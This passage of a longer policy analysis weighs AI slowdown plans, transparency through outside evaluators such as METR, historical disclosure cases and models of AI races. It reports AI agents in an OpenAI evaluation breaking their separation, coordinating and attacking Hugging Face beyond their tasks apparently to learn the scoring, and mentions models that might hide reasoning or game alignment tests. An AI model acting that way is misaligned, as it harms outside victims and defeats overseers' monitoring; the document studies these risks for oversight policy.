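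The author nevertheless thinks a crude slowdown is only probably better than nothing, and gives three ways it could leave the world worse off. It could use up the political will for a better slowdown later. The party that slows down could lose its lead. And the world could accumulate more compute during the slowdown, which would make later progress faster and more dangerous.

Suppose that a crude slowdown rules out a well-run one later by using up political will, while doing nothing now leaves a probability q of getting the well-run one. By a rough calculation from the author's figures, waiting then gives a (20 + 75q)% chance of a great future, which exceeds the crude slowdown's 50% only if q is above 40%. The AI Futures Project estimates a 5 to 20% chance of something like Plan A, which would put the chance of a great future from waiting at 24 to 35%. So lost political will alone would not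 make the crude slowdown a mistake, unless refusing it made a well-run one much more likely.

All these percentages are judgements, because there has never been a ten-year AI slowdown whose effect could be measured. Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, that the team still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy, and that nobody had publicly worked through any rival plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth. The figure for a crude slowdown is therefore probably based on less analysis than the figure for Plan A.

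Greenblatt, who also co-wrote Plan A, put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under strong international cooperation, about 45% under Plan D and 75% if almost nobody makes an effort. Plan D would therefore leave about a 55% chance of avoiding takeover, whereas the other author gives it a 20% chance of leading to a great future. Both estimates can be right, because people could avoid an AI takeover and still end up under a dictatorship. But a reader who cares mainly about takeover would start from a much better baseline than one who counts every way of missing a great future.

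AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* takes no firm view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, but it recommends "a strong 'probably'" as the first guess. The Plan A author's figures support that guess. They also show why it needs checking for each proposal, since the crude slowdown and Plan A both last ten years but differ by 45 points.

### What people do with the time

The Plan A author attributes much of that difference to three things that a slowdown may or may not make possible.

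Help from AI systems themselves may matter most. Solving alignment well enough to avoid the worst outcomes might take human researchers hundreds or thousands of years. Large numbers of fast AI systems could do the work much sooner, if developers are allowed to build systems capable enough to help and can make them safe enough to use. A cap that stops development at low capability rules this out.

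Researchers also need to study the right kind of system. The author imagines a long slowdown before the invention of the transformer. Safety researchers would have studied older designs and then had to discard most of their findings.

The third is developers' ability to accept a "safety tax", a loss of efficiency in exchange for a safer design. Many current models reason in written words, which people and monitoring software can read. A model might reason more efficiently in "neuralese", an internal numerical form that nobody can read, and a company in a close race would be tempted to switch to it. Under a verified slowdown, all parties could ban neuralese and use extra compute to reach the same capability without it.

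A five-year slowdown that does well on all three could therefore reduce the risk more than a ten-year halt at a low level of capability. The crude slowdown does badly on at least two of them, because its caps also restrict safety research and leave no spare compute for safer designs.

How long a slowdown needs to last depends on what the time is for. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the most promising use is to have AI systems do alignment research. He contrasts this with a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to enhance human intelligence until people are clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. A three-year slowdown could thus be valuable to someone who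 relies on AI researchers but nearly worthless to someone who relies on enhanced humans, who would need a much longer one.

A longer slowdown also has more time to break down. A member of the Plan A team estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be nearly 7% a year, and a slowdown would have a one in eight chance of lasting 30 years intact. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last decades, so it would face this risk for longer. The person who made the three estimates cites the risk of breakdown as a reason to prefer Plan A to a complete halt.

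### When the risk of collapse is too high

A simple calculation shows how likely collapse must be before a partial plan is worse than none. Suppose that the plan gives a 50% chance of a good future if it holds and 5% if it collapses, while having no plan gives 20%. If the probability of collapse is c, the value of the plan is

50(1 − c) + 5c = 50 − 45c

This falls below 20 when c is greater than 30/45, or about 67%. In general, if the plan is worth H when it holds and C when it collapses, and having no plan is worth N, the break-even probability is

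c* = (H − N) / (H − C)

| Plan holds (H) | Plan collapses (C) | No plan (N) | Break-even chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 20 | 67% |
| 50 | 0 | 20 | 60% |
| 50 | 15 | 20 | 86% |
| 35 | 5 | 20 | 50% |
| 25 | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 5 | 40 | 22% |

With a 50% chance of collapse, the plan in the first row is worth 27.5, still more than having no plan. If it were worth only 35 when it held, the same chance of collapse would make it worth no more than having no plan. A weak plan can therefore be worse in expectation than no plan, even if it will probably hold. Making the collapse somewhat worse has less effect here, because in most rows collapse is already close to the worst possible outcome.

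This is only an illustration, because the Plan A author did not give separate values for a crude slowdown that holds and one that collapses. The published 50% may already allow for collapse, in which case subtracting for it again would count the same risk twice. If the 50% is an average over an even chance of collapse, and a collapse is worth 5%, a slowdown that holds must be worth 95%, and the break-even chance of collapse would rise to 83%. The team's 50% chance of breakdown also includes deals that degrade without ending, which might do less damage than a sudden collapse.

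There is also disagreement about whether a plan that collapses is better than no plan. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if Plan A failed, the resulting race would be faster and more dangerous than if the plan had never started, because of the compute built in the meantime. *Plan A by AI 2040* replies that speed may not be a major cause of the risk. It adds that the danger also depends on how much people know about alignment when an intelligence explosion begins, and that they would know more after several years of slowdown.

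If the extra knowledge outweighs the extra speed, even a collapsed plan is better than none (C > N), so the plan isn't a mistake, however likely it is to collapse. This defence works better for a plan that supports safety research than for crude caps that hold that research back, because researchers would have learned less under the caps by the time the race resumed.

### How dangerous the baseline is

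Much of the disagreement about partial plans comes from different expectations of what would happen without them. Forethought compares two views. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster cannot make matters much worse. But if that risk is only 10%, and shortages of compute would prevent a rapid intelligence explosion by default, a failed deal that left behind a large stock of compute could cause one.

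To see how much the baseline matters by itself, suppose everyone agrees that a plan would halve the default risk if it held and halve the chance of a good future if it collapsed.

| Default risk | No plan | Plan holds | Plan collapses | Break-even chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 50.5 | 0.5 | 99% |
| 80% | 20 | 60 | 10 | 80% |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 25 | 50% |
| 10% | 90 | 95 | 45 | 10% |

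Under these assumptions, the plan breaks even when its chance of collapse equals the default risk. If the plan has a 30% chance of collapsing, someone who puts the default risk at 80% should support it, and someone who puts it at 10% should oppose it, even though they agree on how the plan works. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, so the second view is not unusual.

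But pessimism about the baseline does not justify every partial plan. People who think disaster is nearly certain often think so because they expect alignment to take decades, so they should expect little from a three-year plan. Suppose such a plan raises the chance of a good future from 1% to 2% if it holds and lowers it to 0.5% if it collapses. The break-even chance of collapse is 67%, as in the first example, but the plan can add at most one percentage point to the chance of a good future. A pessimist, who has little to lose from a flawed plan, may also have little to gain from it, and the effort might do more good elsewhere.

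The baseline also limits how much delay is worthwhile when there is no danger of collapse. Carlsmith points out that people keep dying while they wait for the benefits of safe superintelligence, and that other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, remain possible. He puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. He argues that even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for several years if the risk starts out at least moderately high.

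Carlsmith contrasts this with a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which counts only the interests of people alive now. It generally favours a delay of a few years at most, even if the initial risk is as high as 99%, because the case for waiting depends on how fast the risk falls. Carlsmith gives much more weight to future generations and so accepts a longer delay.

But he also criticises advocates of slowing down who think a risk of 1% or less is enough to justify it, without asking how quickly research is reducing that risk. If the whole risk is 1%, a slowdown can reduce it by at most one percentage point. If each year of delay has to remove at least 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, even a perfectly run slowdown should end within ten years.

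## Transparency to outsiders without enforcement

Transparency is the easiest part of a slowdown plan to adopt alone. A company can open its records without waiting for its rivals, and a legislature can require publication without deciding how fast AI should advance. By December 2026 several companies had tried transparency, while no American law gave a regulator the power to stop a training run. Competitors also learn from what companies publish, which raises separate problems. This section considers what the public, independent evaluators and regulators can do with the information.

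### From disclosure to restraint

Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, but writes in a personal capacity. She thinks evaluators should, for now, spend less effort auditing companies' claims and more on producing evidence about which practices are dangerous. She also thinks they should publish enough of that evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.

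With that evidence, people could start to write rules. Legislators need to know about a practice before they can limit it, and Cotra doubts that anyone can set safety standards without a shared picture of what companies do now. Scientists outside the industry would suffer as much as anyone from a catastrophe but gain less from faster AI development, so she expects standards they helped write to give more weight to safety. Publishing the evidence also lets outside scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to rely on a friendly one.

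Once companies have stated their practices publicly, outsiders can notice when they depart from them. For example, many AI companies have said they will avoid putting much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, because this might teach the models to hide it. Several have since reported applying such pressure by accident.

Finally, someone has to react to what is disclosed. A court can hold a company liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, and published evidence may show what the company knew. Amodei wants any new AI law to preserve this liability, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability cannot ensure safety by itself. Customers can buy elsewhere, and employees can object or leave. An Anthropic employee's public resignation in September 2026 helped bring the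 safety debate to a wide audience, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Disclosure can help even if nobody outside the company reacts, as long as it is willing to fix problems it did not know about. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test of some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had its own reasons to fix them. Enforcement matters more when a company knows about a danger and accepts it because stopping would be expensive.

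### Compiling the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was the most ambitious attempt to inform outsiders about several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down.

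One of the METR researchers who compiled the report has described how the process limited what they could learn. They had to justify each question in advance by showing an obvious connection to misalignment. So they could ask whether a company used neuralese, the unreadable form of reasoning, and all four companies said they did not. But they could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, which might have revealed dangers they had not thought of. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints.

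Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers. For months, while the companies decided what to redact, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the material. When the researchers could talk to others, they heard considerations they had not thought of. In a related test inside one company, a single METR employee had to keep the findings from even a manager for three weeks.

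The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its information, it could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected these decisions.

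### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are meant to overcome some of these limits by working inside a company. In September 2026, Amodei promised one such team ongoing access. The team would check Anthropic's safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the company's finished models and how it trains them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the terms. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information and decides what falls within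 them. Anthropic's stated reasons are that some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

METR published its first results from this closer access in November. The work ran from mid-August to the end of October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

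Readers could not check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the predefined categories announced in October.

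An earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had stricter formal terms but no redactions. The reviewers worked only from a report that Anthropic had already written.

| METR's work | What METR could examine | Company's control over publication | Effect of redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and answers from four companies | Redaction, and silent withdrawal | None important to the conclusions, except where noted |
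| Review of misalignment risks | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction | None |
| Assessment of research speed | Internal data and interviews at Anthropic | Redaction | Most of the most informative evidence withheld |

A company gains little from the right to veto a review if it has chosen everything the evaluators see. Deeper access does not automatically give the public more evidence, because evaluators also learn more that the company wants to keep from its rivals, and it may veto the review to protect that information.

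Even without enforcement, transparency to outsiders can correct what a company says about itself. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

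The rest of the programme was at an earlier stage. In September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up independent evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and aimed to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

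OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's commitment by saying that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access, Berkowitz reported. In October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities. The test was a visit for a particular purpose and involved less access than the ongoing arrangement Amodei described.

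### How disclosure might make things worse

Disclosure backfires only if it changes someone's behaviour for the worse.

One way is by reassuring voters and legislators, who may stop pressing for rules to control a company if they believe evaluators already have it under control. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence and staff for that role, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would fail the independence standards for financial auditors.

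Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. Karpf also expects many evaluators to eventually apply for jobs at the company if they earn far less than the employees beside them. METR takes no payment from the companies for its assessments and raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in six months, which answers part of the objection about money but leaves the evaluators' lack of authority unaddressed.

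These criticisms show that embedded evaluators are a weak check. They are worse than no check only if the public overrates them and demands less as a result, and so far there is little sign of that. Amodei followed the voluntary commitment with a request for legislation, and METR announced that most of its best evidence was missing, which gave readers a reason for caution. The danger would be greater if companies offered evaluators as a substitute for legislation, or if METR had no right to disclose that it had accepted redactions.

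Disclosure can also change how the person disclosing behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid when the estimate was too high suggested about $20, and this rose to about $24 when the volunteers knew of the incentive. The volunteers did not discount the advice enough to offset the difference. The experiment shows that disclosure can leave its audience worse off when nothing else limits the person disclosing, though AI companies face more scrutiny than advisers in a laboratory.

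A company may also stop looking for problems that it would have to publish. Suppose that an investigation costs it 1, has a 20% chance of finding a fault, and saves 10 if it does, because early repair is cheaper. The expected gain is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so the company investigates. If it must publish whatever it finds, and bad publicity costs 6, the expected gain becomes 0.2 × (10 − 6) − 1 = −0.2, so the company does better not to investigate. If outsiders might expose a neglected fault later, adding 2 to its expected cost, then finding the fault early saves 12. The expected gain rises to 0.2 × (12 − 6) − 1 = 0.2, and the company investigates again. A duty to publish therefore works better when it comes with a duty to test or with evaluators who can investigate for themselves.

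Finally, people may get used to breaches that nobody punishes. When several companies admit to the same lapse, each looks less unusual, and a new company may conclude that the stated practice is optional. The accidental training on models' written reasoning could have this effect. But disclosure does harm only if it leads to breaches that would not have happened if companies had kept their lapses secret. Publishing lapses that would have occurred anyway at least gives others a chance to object.

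### Pollution reports and surgeons' report cards

Governments have used disclosure to influence behaviour in other fields for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. In 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, the US Congress required factories to report their annual releases of several hundred toxic chemicals. The law set no limit on the releases. The government published the first reports, known as the Toxics Release Inventory, in 1989.

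*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) studied 436 listed companies and found that those with figures in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day of publication. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Reported releases fell by nearly half over about ten years.

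Some of that fall would have happened anyway, and some of it may not have been real. The law took effect nationwide at once, so researchers had no obvious comparison group. Congress also tightened air pollution rules in 1990. Factories that used less than a threshold amount of a chemical did not have to report it. Lori Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, calculated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts, since a factory that drops just below the threshold disappears from the figures but keeps polluting. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, found that large reported reductions did not always match government air monitor readings.

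The inventory supports the view that disclosure can change behaviour even when no limits are imposed. But unlike voluntary disclosure, this disclosure was enforceable, because the government could fine factories that failed to report. Similarly, under SB 53, California can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its published safety framework.

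Disclosure had a worse effect in heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Surgeons who thought the adjustment was inadequate could improve their figures by avoiding the sickest patients. In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein (1996), 63% of the heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on such patients.

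*Is More Information Better?*, by David Dranove and colleagues (2003), tested whether this was happening by comparing elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. It found that surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania had begun to operate on healthier people, which would reduce the death rate after surgery even if nobody received better care. The researchers therefore also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons could not choose who belonged to that group. Costs rose in this group and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sicker patients. The report cards also helped match patients to suitable hospitals, but Dranove and his colleagues concluded that, at least in the short run, they did more harm than good.

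Other researchers reached more favourable conclusions. Edward Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that New York's adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths within 30 days among elderly bypass patients fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally, and saw no sign that New Yorkers had to go to other states for surgery. But both studies measured results only among people who had the operation. Dranove and colleagues' study is better evidence about the overall effect because it includes patients whom surgeons may have turned away.

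In this measured case, disclosure alone appears to have backfired because of the choice of what to publish. An AI developer judged by a few published scores could similarly train its models to do well on those tests, or publish results only for its safer models. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has taught models to game alignment tests. Evaluators who can examine the training process and choose their own tests are harder to mislead in these ways than people who see only a company's published scores.

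Drinking water is a more encouraging example. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to report each year on contaminants, and larger ones had to mail the report to their customers. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found that the mailing requirement reduced violations by 30 to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57%. These suppliers already had to meet legal limits on contaminants, so customers learned whether their supplier had broken a rule, which was clearer than a list of quantities, and regulators could act if it had. The United States had no comparable limits on AI training in 2026.

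### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest test of disclosure in AI so far began with an attack in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of many AI agents, which it had meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, though the attack had nothing to do with their assigned tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

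OpenAI allowed two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee to investigate. They spent six days on its premises and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI could redact anything non-public and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR reported that, apart from the redactions it described, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

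A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require this after sufficiently serious incidents.

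The official response grew over the following months:

- By 10 September, Axios was reporting a Senate investigation of the attack.
- On 15 September, members of a House committee met representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and METR, as EconoTimes reported.
- On 30 September, METR's president gave written testimony to the Senate.
- In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer-protection inquiry. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that it sought documents about safety incidents.
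- On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

That sequence does not show that METR's report caused the response. The attack had an outside victim with its own security records, so officials would probably have learned of it anyway. The Federal Trade Commission had begun its inquiry during the summer. OpenAI had also started to slow down before METR published its report on 26 August. Earlier that month, the company announced that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described a wider slowdown as already under way.

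METR's contribution was probably to show why the attack mattered. Hugging Face could see from its records what the agents had done to its systems, but OpenAI held the agents' reasoning. The investigators learned from that reasoning that some agents had joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task, and that some had risked their own scores to help the group. Amodei cited the investigation when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" in the essay where he called for slower AI development. METR's testimony also gave the Senate an account from someone other than OpenAI.

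The investigation bears less directly on California's lawsuit. Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack depends largely on what had happened before and how the company responded. METR's agreed scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI had described the earlier incidents and the later compromise in August at Black Hat, a security conference. Those events had no victim outside the company, so they might have remained secret if OpenAI had not chosen to reveal them.

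The lawsuit also means that this was not a test of transparency without any enforcement. California could sue without a new AI law, and a court could impose costs on OpenAI. But the suit came four months after the attack and depended on harm that was already identifiable. General liability law would be much less useful against a danger whose first sign was an irreversible catastrophe.

OpenAI's experience may make other companies more reluctant to be open, even if California would have sued without the investigation. While drafting its report, METR worried that its findings might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and it says this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. A legal duty to report serious incidents and admit investigators would prevent companies from avoiding scrutiny by staying silent. It would require penalties for companies that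 refused, but not the power to stop their projects.

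## Transparency to competitors

Whatever an AI company tells the public, it also tells its rivals. Some information shows how far ahead a company is, such as METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Other information, such as training code and experimental results, shows how the company got there. Learning a rival's position can change how much risk a company will take to keep up, while learning the rival's methods also makes the company faster.

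### A race between two teams

The standard warning about rivals who know each other's position comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works. If the system doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

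A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. Suppose first that each knows only its own capability, x, and expects the other to set its safety at half its capability. The other team's score is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so a team that chooses safety s scores x − s and wins with that probability. Its expected payoff is s(x − s), which is highest when s = x/2, so each team does best by following the same rule as the other. Stronger teams take more care because they have a better chance of winning anyway.

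Suppose both teams' capabilities are public and one team leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing less than s − Δ. The follower gets nothing from losing, so it will try this whenever s − Δ is above zero. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to Δ, unless Δ is greater than 1, in which case it can choose complete safety and still win.

| Capabilities | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
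|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.4 | 25% | 0% |

Public knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the close race much more dangerous and the unequal one safe. Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might draw, the risk is 42% with public knowledge and 33% when each team knows only its own capability. If neither team knows even its own capability, neither can tell whether cutting corners would help, so both choose complete safety and there is no risk.

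The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive show how far this depends on the settings:

| Teams | µ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A high µ means that capability matters much more than cutting corners. Private knowledge is then dangerous only in the rare case that both teams are weak, while public knowledge is dangerous whenever they are close in capability, which is more common. In the third row, lower enmity reverses the result, making public knowledge the safer of the two. A follower that partly welcomes its rival's success is less willing to risk a disaster to prevent it, so a leader that can see its lead can maintain twice as much safety as before. Weak teams that cannot see their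 rivals' capability still risk a disaster to win.

### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model two states race to build a dangerous technology, and a state with score k₁ beats one with score k₂ with probability

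exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The number m measures how strongly a lead affects who wins the race. At m = 0 the outcome is a coin toss, and as m grows the results approach those of the earlier model. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives it a 95% chance.

In the main simulation, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive (m above about 6). Below that, it is safer. Two states that know they are close cut corners because a small gain in score might settle the race. When luck can overturn a small gain, they have much less reason to cut corners and quickly become more careful. With private knowledge, much of the danger comes from states that fear they are behind, and these states become careful more slowly as luck matters more. The difference can be small even in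 a decisive race. With no luck at all, the earlier formulas give a risk of about 49.5% at these settings whether knowledge is public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up its missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information would have removed much of the reason to hurry. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 instead gave the Americans more reason to hurry, because it showed that a close rival had beaten them. They launched their own satellite within four months. These cases show that accurate information can either reduce or increase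 the pressure to hurry, but the researchers chose them to fit the model, so the cases cannot show which effect is more common.

### How well the models fit AI in 2026

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is better early in a race, when progress is uncertain, and secrecy is safer near the end. By that reasoning, openness was riskier in 2026 than when they wrote. They cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, whereas Kokotajlo's median estimate for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028. If AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, a small lead could soon become overwhelming. A lead is worth less in an ordinary market, because customers can switch when a rival releases a better model.

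Some of the other assumptions fit less well. Complete ignorance, the safest condition in both models, is impossible because anyone can test the AI systems that companies release. Companies can still hide how good their unreleased systems are. A trailing company could also lose control of a system, whereas in the basic versions of both models the danger comes only from the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that danger from trailing competitors makes the race riskier, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions.

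The most important difference between these models and reality is that teams in the models choose their safety level once, while real companies can watch each other and respond. Information about a rival therefore also lets a company slow down on condition that the rival does too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate below their top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can agree to keep pace with safety research, each intending to race if it catches the other racing.

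Secrecy makes it harder for firms to deter each other from cheating on a slowdown. Suppose two firms slow to the pace of safety research, which is half their top speed, and new models stay hidden for six months. A firm that cheats can then gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain the slower pace however open they are, and if the risk is high enough, they can sustain it despite long delays in detecting cheating. Between those levels, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. Even then, both firms may still race, because neither gains by slowing down if it is sure the other will not.

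In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), openness can do harm even when firms can respond. Each firm can permanently stop developing but doesn't know whether its rival would ever stop. When information travels fast, a firm loses little by waiting to see whether its rival stops first. So if trust is at an intermediate level, faster monitoring can destroy an arrangement in which both firms would have stopped at once. Still faster monitoring restores it, because a firm that stops can then expect its rival to notice and follow.

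Experiments offer some evidence on how people react to a rival's position. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one, and players who fell behind tended to take more risks than those ahead.

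This is a reason to doubt that a company will relax when it learns it is far behind, but the evidence is weak because the researchers looked for these patterns only after finding no support for the hypotheses they had registered in advance. The experiment also did not compare openness with secrecy, since every player could see the opponent's progress. And a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

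### Publishing how the systems work

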